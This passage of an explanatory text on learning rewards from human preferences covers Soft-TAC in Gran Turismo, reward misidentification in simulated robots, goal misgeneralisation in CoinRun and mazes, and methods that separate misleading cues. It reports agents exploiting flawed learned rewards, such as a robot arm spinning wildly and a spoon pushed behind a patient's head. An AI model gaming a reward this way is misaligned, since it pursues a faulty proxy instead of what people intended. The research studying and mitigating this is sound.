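Soft-TAC limits the influence of occasional mistaken answers, but it can also limit the influence of correct answers that strongly contradict the learned reward. Suppose 95 of 100 comparisons come from open road, where the driver prefers the faster clip, and five come from near a police car, where the driver prefers the slower one. Early in training, a reward network might score the faster clip 5 points higher everywhere. The slope for each police comparison is then 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. With Soft-TAC, the network might therefore never learn the exception, even if it could represent it.

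### The comparisons and the weights

All the driving comparisons came from the Circuit de la Sarthe, the 13.6-kilometre Le Mans track, and used 19 of the game's 552 cars. For fast driving, Muslimani and colleagues recorded 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers. A program labelled 1,429 of the 1,540 possible pairs, marking the drive with the shorter lap time as better, so nobody had to judge the driving.

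For the aggressive and timid styles, they recorded 79 races in which the car started last, behind 19 opponents. The drivers were agents trained on modified versions of the reward for GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Experts ranked small groups of drives in the same car from most aggressive to most timid. Signs of aggression were frequent overtaking attempts, collisions and leaving the track, while timid cars kept their distance. A ranking of five drives gives ten pairs and a ranking of three gives three, for a total of 118 pairs across all groups.

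The reward was a weighted sum, and the researchers learned only one or two of its weights through training. For fast driving, they learned the weight on progress, the distance gained along the track's centre line at each step. For aggressive and timid driving, they learned the weights on overtaking and collisions. The overtaking term rewards gaining ground on nearby opponents and penalises losing it. The collision term penalises contact by the square of the speed difference. The researchers fixed all the other weights in advance and limited the learned ones to between 0 and 15. They then trained new agents on each learned reward to drive all 552 cars.

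These experiments therefore provide little evidence about reward networks. Muslimani and colleagues did train networks on people's ratings of two simulated robots. With Soft-TAC, the resulting agents did better for six of seven people on a robot arm and for three of six on a one-legged hopper, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Fast driving

These are the results of solo races on Sarthe, averaged over six training runs for each reward:

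| Reward | Progress weight | Lap time | Lap time relative to the built-in driver | Unfinished laps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.03 s | 0.991 | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | About 0.5 | 277.71 s | 0.996 | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | About 7.0 | 270.72 s | 0.971 | 1.2 |

The Soft-TAC cars were 7 seconds a lap faster than the cross-entropy cars and 5.3 seconds faster than the default cars. Both differences are statistically significant. The cross-entropy cars were slower than the default cars, even though every label favoured speed.

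Muslimani and colleagues attribute this to a few pairs that the reward ranked wrongly, which cancelled the effect of the others under cross-entropy. Since the labels came directly from lap times, the errors probably arose because the reward could not rank these pairs correctly with the weights it had, not because the pairs were mislabelled.

Different learned weights fit the comparisons almost equally well. The TAC was 0.97 with Soft-TAC and 0.965 with cross-entropy, or about 21 and 25 of the 1,429 pairs misranked, respectively. All six Soft-TAC runs had the same TAC, although one learned a weight of 3.94 and the other five learned weights between 7.23 and 8.20. The size of the weight therefore seems to depend mostly on the shape of the penalty and on when training stops.

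A larger weight on progress makes every other term relatively less important, which helps when the goal is a fast lap. An engineer could have tried weights of 2, 4 and 8 by hand. Without a comparison against hand-picked weights like these, it is hard to know how much the 1,429 pairs contributed beyond showing that more progress is better.

### Aggressive and timid driving

For the other two styles, each car started a three-lap race in 20th place. The weights below are medians, because one timid run learned a much higher collision penalty than the others. The behaviour figures are averages, and a final position of 1 means first:

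| Style sought | Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off the track | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Aggressive | Cross-entropy | 1.3 | 0 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| Aggressive | Soft-TAC | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| Timid | Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
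| Timid | Cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Timid | Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 19.2 |

The two Soft-TAC styles are easy to tell apart. The aggressive cars had 24 times as many collisions as the timid ones and finished about one and a half places higher. But they did not finish significantly higher than cars using the default reward, and their average position was slightly lower.

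The aggressive cars also attempted no more overtakes than the default cars, although the overtaking weight was more than five times as high. Most of their extra aggression was hitting other cars and leaving the track. In the recordings, collisions and overtaking were both signs of an aggressive drive, so a reward that penalised collisions would have fitted the rankings less well. Someone may want a car to overtake boldly without hitting anyone, but the rankings don't separate overtaking from collisions.

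Setting the style by hand worked better in another experiment on the Le Mans track. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, penalised cars for coming within a chosen distance of an opponent, up to two metres lengthwise and one metre sideways. In races between five cars of the same model, smaller sideways distances led to more collisions but also better finishing positions and more wins. The cars otherwise kept GT Sophy's usual rewards, including its collision penalties, which may be why driving closer improved their results. Gaining places may also be easier against four identical cars than against 19 opponents.

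For timid driving, Soft-TAC's advantage over the default reward is statistically clear on all four measures. Its advantage over cross-entropy is less certain, because none of the four differences remains significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rewards learned for timid driving ranked only about a third of the pairs correctly, with a TAC of about minus 0.27 for Soft-TAC and minus 0.32 for cross-entropy. One likely reason is that the overtaking weight couldn't go below zero, and it was at zero in every run. Ranking timid drives higher may have required a penalty for gaining on opponents. The agents still drove timidly, because they got nothing extra for overtaking and a large penalty for contact.

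The researchers' choice of which agents to report also widened the gap between styles. They saved agents throughout training and, for every reward, picked the most aggressive ones for one half of the table and the most timid for the other. The default reward was the same in both halves, but its cars had 9.3 collisions per race in the aggressive half and 4.4 in the timid half.

### A different track

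Muslimani and colleagues then used the fast-driving rewards from Sarthe to train new agents on Autodrome Lago Maggiore, where corners and changes in height matter more than speed on long straights. Laps averaged 135.85 seconds with Soft-TAC, 137.39 with cross-entropy and 136.33 with the default reward. The researchers report that Soft-TAC was 1.4 seconds faster than cross-entropy and 0.4 faster than the default, slightly less than the differences between these averages.

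The reward remained usable, but its advantage over the default fell from 1.9 per cent of the lap time on Sarthe to about 0.4 per cent, which is only about twice its standard error. The advantage may have shrunk because a high weight on progress suits a track with long straights better than one with many corners.

Every cue was available in this test, since software can measure progress along the centre line at Maggiore just as it can at Sarthe. The agents also practised on the new track before the researchers timed them. The test shows that one balance of reward terms works on two layouts. Deciding what a driver would want on a road without the police cars or guard rail seen in training is much harder.

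The researchers report no test of the aggressive and timid rewards on another track. Those rewards may transfer less well, because the collision penalty grows with the square of the difference in speed. The penalty for contact at a difference of 10 metres per second is 25 times the penalty at 2, so the same weight may discourage bumping less in slow corners. This could matter on Maggiore, which Ma and colleagues describe as having tight hairpins.

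An empty track would be a real test of a missing cue, because the overtaking and collision terms are both zero without opponents. The two rewards share all their other weights, so agents trained there on either one should learn to drive alike. That would be correct if aggression only concerns how a driver treats other cars. But if the experts also had late braking or cutting corners in mind, the reward would lose that part of the style when there were no other cars.

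## Learned rewards that predict preferences but produce the wrong behaviour

The timid reward in Gran Turismo 7 ranked only about a third of its comparisons correctly, yet the cars trained on it drove timidly. The opposite failure is harder to spot, because a learned reward can predict nearly every held-out comparison and still produce bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification and measure it on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

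Their experiments, and the others below, use robots, mazes and simple games, so the results apply to lane preferences only by analogy. The success rates can't be used to estimate how often a car would fail. But the guard-rail problem carries over directly, because it arises wherever two cues always occur together.

### Three robot tasks

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to spoon food into a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues used each simulator's true reward to choose the preferred option in each comparison.

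They trained an expert on the true reward and replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones, much as D-REX does. For each task this gave 324 runs of varying quality, and therefore 52,326 possible pairs. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from all of these pairs, and a new policy then trained on that reward for a million steps. The accuracy figures below come from 1,770 further comparisons between 60 new runs, and the policy results are averages over three training runs:

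| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Policy trained on | Success rate | Score on true reward | Score on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 10% | −42.7 | 45.0 |
| Reacher | | True reward | 82.7% | −5.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 60.3% | −27.4 | 277.2 |
| Feeding | | True reward | 99% | 128.9 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 1.3% | −47.2 | 16.6 |
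| Itch Scratching | | True reward | 97% | 248.4 | 10.3 |

A low success rate alone doesn't prove that the reward is bad, because the network might have overfitted its training data, or reinforcement learning might have failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. The test accuracy was close to the training accuracy, which is evidence against overfitting. The last column makes a failure of reinforcement learning unlikely, because in all three tasks the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the successful policy did. This suggests that the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour.

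This check can also show that the learned reward did not cause a failure. On the half-cheetah, with the largest dataset, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute that failure to the reinforcement learning.

More comparisons of the same kind helped in one task, Feeding, where success rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with 52,326. Success in Reacher rose only from 4 to 10 per cent, and in Itch Scratching it never got above 1.3 per cent.

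### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the reward network used the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth where it should have used the absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the head, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. A simple reward for closeness is −|d|, which equals d everywhere in front of the mouth, where nearly all the training runs took place. But at 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 while d is +20, so an agent that maximises d pushes the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

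A lane preference could go wrong in the same way. If every recorded drive starts in the left or middle lane and ends in the right lane, ranking the drives by how far right the car is works just as well as ranking them by how close it is to the middle of the right lane. But a car that goes as far right as it can will end up on the verge. Deleting irrelevant features would not prevent this, because lane position is relevant.

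The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked an ordinary folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but it also gave joint speed a slight positive weight, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training runs. If the weight were 0.01, a speed of 5 would add 0.05 to the reward, too little to change many comparisons, but a speed of 500 would add 5, which may be more than the reward for reaching the target.

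### What made the rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the training conditions. In Reacher, the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates don't directly affect the true reward, so they are distractors. Removing them all drastically improved the robot's behaviour, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it got. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the signed-distance error involved a feature that mattered.

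Policies also got worse when simulated people gave imperfect answers. In one case, they answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, which made fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong. In another, they skipped any pair in which both runs were bad. In both cases, the policies did far worse than with perfect answers, even though test accuracy was at least as high. Skipping these pairs removes information about which bad states are worse than others. It produces no wrong labels, so a penalty that resists wrong labels, such as Soft-TAC, would not have fixed the problem.

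Hiding a cause of the preferences from the reward network was worse still. The true reward in Feeding depends partly on how much food reaches the mouth and how much falls. With this information, the learned reward led to a success rate of 97.3 per cent. Without it, the rate was 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. (The 97.3 per cent is well above the 60.3 in the table, probably because this test used a larger reward network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the learned reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task. A similar problem would arise if a driver slowed for police vehicles that the car's sensors didn't detect, since the network would have to attribute the slowing to something else.

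Larger networks did not reliably help. When the dataset was large, performance on Feeding improved steadily with network size, but performance on Reacher improved and then fell below its starting point. With small datasets, larger networks tended to do worse.

Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even with more data, larger networks, perfect answers, no distractors and no hidden causes. It improved dramatically when the researchers added a feature indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, which depends on the tool's position, movement and force together. Levine and colleagues' police rule also depends on a combination of features, but a much simpler one of speed and distance from the police.

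### Why high accuracy gives little protection

Test accuracy measures how well the learned reward predicts preferences between runs like those in the training data. The agent is then trained to maximise that reward, so if the reward is mistakenly high for some state, the agent tends to seek out that state, which the comparisons may never have covered.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error on the data guarantees a good policy, but that any fixed level of error can be too high for some data distributions. For example, suppose a state makes up one in 100,000 steps of the data and the learned reward there is 100 points too high. This adds only 0.001 to the average error per step, yet a policy that stays in that state collects 100 undeserved points at every step. If the state never occurs in the data, its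 error adds nothing to the average, however large it is. The theorem is general, so it applies directly to driving, while the robot results apply only by analogy.

Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, which calculates the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the training states, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 compared with 0.233). On the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning, the larger network was further away (0.707 compared with 0.598). Noisy answers had a similar effect in Feeding.

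The learned reward produced the wrong behaviour here because Tien and colleagues' data, despite including plenty of random behaviour, lacked the new behaviour that only an optimiser would find, such as very fast spinning. McKinney and colleagues suggested a different cause for their result, that their comparisons probably included too little of the clumsy behaviour of beginners.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for leaving familiar states. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original data from the agent's behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance got even worse. The classifier was also a fixed network, so the agent could exploit its errors as well as those in the learned reward. The researchers think other versions of the penalty might still work.

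### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation produces behaviour that looks similar. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an agent keeping its skills in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal. The training reward is correct, but the policy has learned to pursue something that was only correlated with it during training.

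Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

One can tell the two failures apart by scoring the agent in the new situation with the same reward that trained it. The CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward, while the spinning Reacher robot gets an excellent score because the reward itself is wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction between doing well on a faulty substitute for the true reward and pursuing a goal at odds with the training objective.

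The difference between goal misgeneralisation and reward misidentification matters for transfer. Suppose a car's reward correctly gives points only for driving in the right lane, but the car trains on the road with the guard rail on the right and its policy learns to follow the rail. On a new road with the rail on the left, it drives in the left lane. More training there with the same reward should correct this. If the reward instead gives points for following the rail, more training makes the car follow it more reliably. Retraining on a learned reward therefore protects against goal misgeneralisation but not against reward misidentification. A car could have both problems at once.

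### Colour, shape and the order of training

When two cues predict the goal equally well, the network and its training determine which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) mostly found the opposite. They trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, so colour and shape predicted the reward together throughout training. The test mazes contained two objects, which could separate the cues, such as a blue cross and a red ring. The main analysis covered 108 agents, each tested on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced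 the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly chose crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects.

Most of the agents had trained on two goals, one after the other. They often kept pursuing features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. A feature shared by both goals became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature became less attractive than it would otherwise have been.

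Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. Each feature has a value and a salience, which determines how fast its value grows. An object's value is the sum of its feature values, and training raises the goal's value to a target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 4, and crosses have a salience of 3 while red and diamonds have a salience of 1:

| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of diamond |
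|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, so the red diamond is 3 points short of its target. Red and diamond are equally salient, so each gains 1.5. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one goal, its average prediction error for agents with two goals was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for random guessing.

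Because these agents trained on a correct reward, the study provides direct evidence about policies but only indirect evidence about reward networks. It used one type of network, one training algorithm and one training run per agent. By analogy, a reward network that has learned to base reward on the rail on one road might give the lane too little weight on the next, even if the later data include both. This possibility is a reason to separate the cues early in training, but none of these studies tested it on a road.

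### Training where the cues come apart

Broader training data works well against goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used three maze games in which a substitute goal, such as "go to the corner", usually matched the true goal, such as "reach the cheese". For the agent to learn the true goal from randomly drawn levels, the two goals had to differ in about 10 per cent of levels in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third.

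Choosing levels well reduces this number. The researchers used a program that favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese falls short whenever the cheese isn't in the corner, so the program picks more of those levels. In that game, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than random levels because it estimated the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, which rarely scored well on the levels that separated the goals.

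Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels. A misidentified reward breaks this assumption. If the reward favours the guard rail, a car that follows the rail into the left lane has no shortfall under that reward, so nothing leads the program to pick that road. For a learned reward, the broader data has to include new human judgements or demonstrations as well as new roads.

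### Asking about what the agent now does

Tien and colleagues tried to correct the reward by repeatedly collecting preferences about the latest policy's behaviour. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new runs from the policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, then updated the reward and the policy. Performance stayed poor and test error stayed very low, even though the new comparisons covered the behaviour that the reward had wrongly encouraged. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show whether more rounds, or more weight on the new comparisons, would have worked. It does suggest that sending a few bad drives back for comparison is not a reliable fix.

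Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for better questions to ask about a fixed collection of runs. They built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. Successful runs go straight to the goal and stop, so calm water predicts success, and a confused reward may be high wherever the agent stops. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not during testing.

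Their method, IMPEC, sorts runs into a ranked list. It picks the run whose place in the list should tell the network most about its weights, then asks for comparisons until it finds that place. Sorting saves effort because one answer can imply others. If A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody has to compare A with C. A list of 20 runs yields 190 comparisons from at most 69 answers, if the answers are consistent. These are the average true returns over five training runs, with the same number of questions for each method:

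| Task | Ordinary preference learning | Most informative pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, with water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava, with water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, usual goal position | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key, usual colour | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door, usual wall | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

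IMPEC did clearly better on four tasks, mainly because fewer of its training runs settled on the misleading cue. It made little difference on the other two, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is not strong. The method may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since one sorting error produces many wrong comparisons. Choosing informative pairs was often no better than ordinary preference learning here, although it had worked well for the weighted sums on Driver.

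IMPEC also needs some runs in which the cues differ. In the tasks with a usual position or colour, the misleading cue held in 90 per cent of training environments, so IMPEC could learn from the other 10 per cent. Drives from the old guard-rail road include no such runs.

### Asking for reasons

People can supply the missing information in words, as Basu and colleagues found when they asked which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that accepts free-form reasons. It trains a network to represent each run as a list of numbers, and splits this representation into a part aligned with the stated reason and a remainder. Training makes the aligned part explain the preference and, in the stricter version, also pushes the remainder's score to be equal for both runs.

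In simulated tests, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour. After the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward network trained on the picking task alone predicted 54 per cent of comparisons correctly, down from 98 per cent. Adding a second task raised this to 60 per cent, and adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82 per cent. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was 78 per cent.

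The second task mattered because its larger cube was blue instead of red. A sentence about size doesn't identify which of the network's inputs show size, so with a single task, the network could link "larger" to the colour red and still fit all the data. The reasons came from a program, and real people may give vague or mistaken ones.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first difficulty when the inputs have names. It uses a language model to identify which of a robot's 19 inputs matter for an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". During training, the method adds noise to each of the other inputs and penalises any resulting change in the reward. On a real robot arm, the gap between the behaviour chosen using the learned reward and the best available behaviour was 45 per cent smaller than with a method that used the instruction only as an extra input.

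In the guard-rail example, "I like the right lane" would mark the rail distance as irrelevant and break the tie without a new road. But the method added noise of at most 1 to each input, so a reward that ignores small changes in the rail distance could still give wrong values when there is no rail and the sensor reads 100. Masks also don't fix a relevant feature that is in the wrong form, such as the signed distance in Feeding. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the inputs the language model marked as relevant were irrelevant.

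### Keeping both explanations

Another option is to learn several rewards that fit the data and postpone choosing between them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After training on levels with the coin at the right, ACE collected images, but no rewards, from 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. It then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

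An agent can maximise the average of the two, which the researchers call the prudent policy. Alternatively, a person can look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the correct one. On 50,000 new levels, the agents got the coin this often:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
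| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did only slightly better than random movement to the right, so it was probably collecting most of its coins by accident. One answer from a person helped more than averaging, but the agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of levels. The test covered a single game with two obvious candidate rewards, and outsiders can't examine how ACE found them. Asking a person to choose between candidates won't produce the correct reward if it isn't among them.

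Averaging also works better in CoinRun than it would on some roads. A player can satisfy both rewards by fetching the coin and then running to the right. With the guard rail on the left, a car can't satisfy both the lane reward and the rail reward, and their average is split evenly between the lanes. If the new road has no rail, and the software gives "no rail" a reward of zero, the average is 0.5 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, so the car keeps right without requesting human input.
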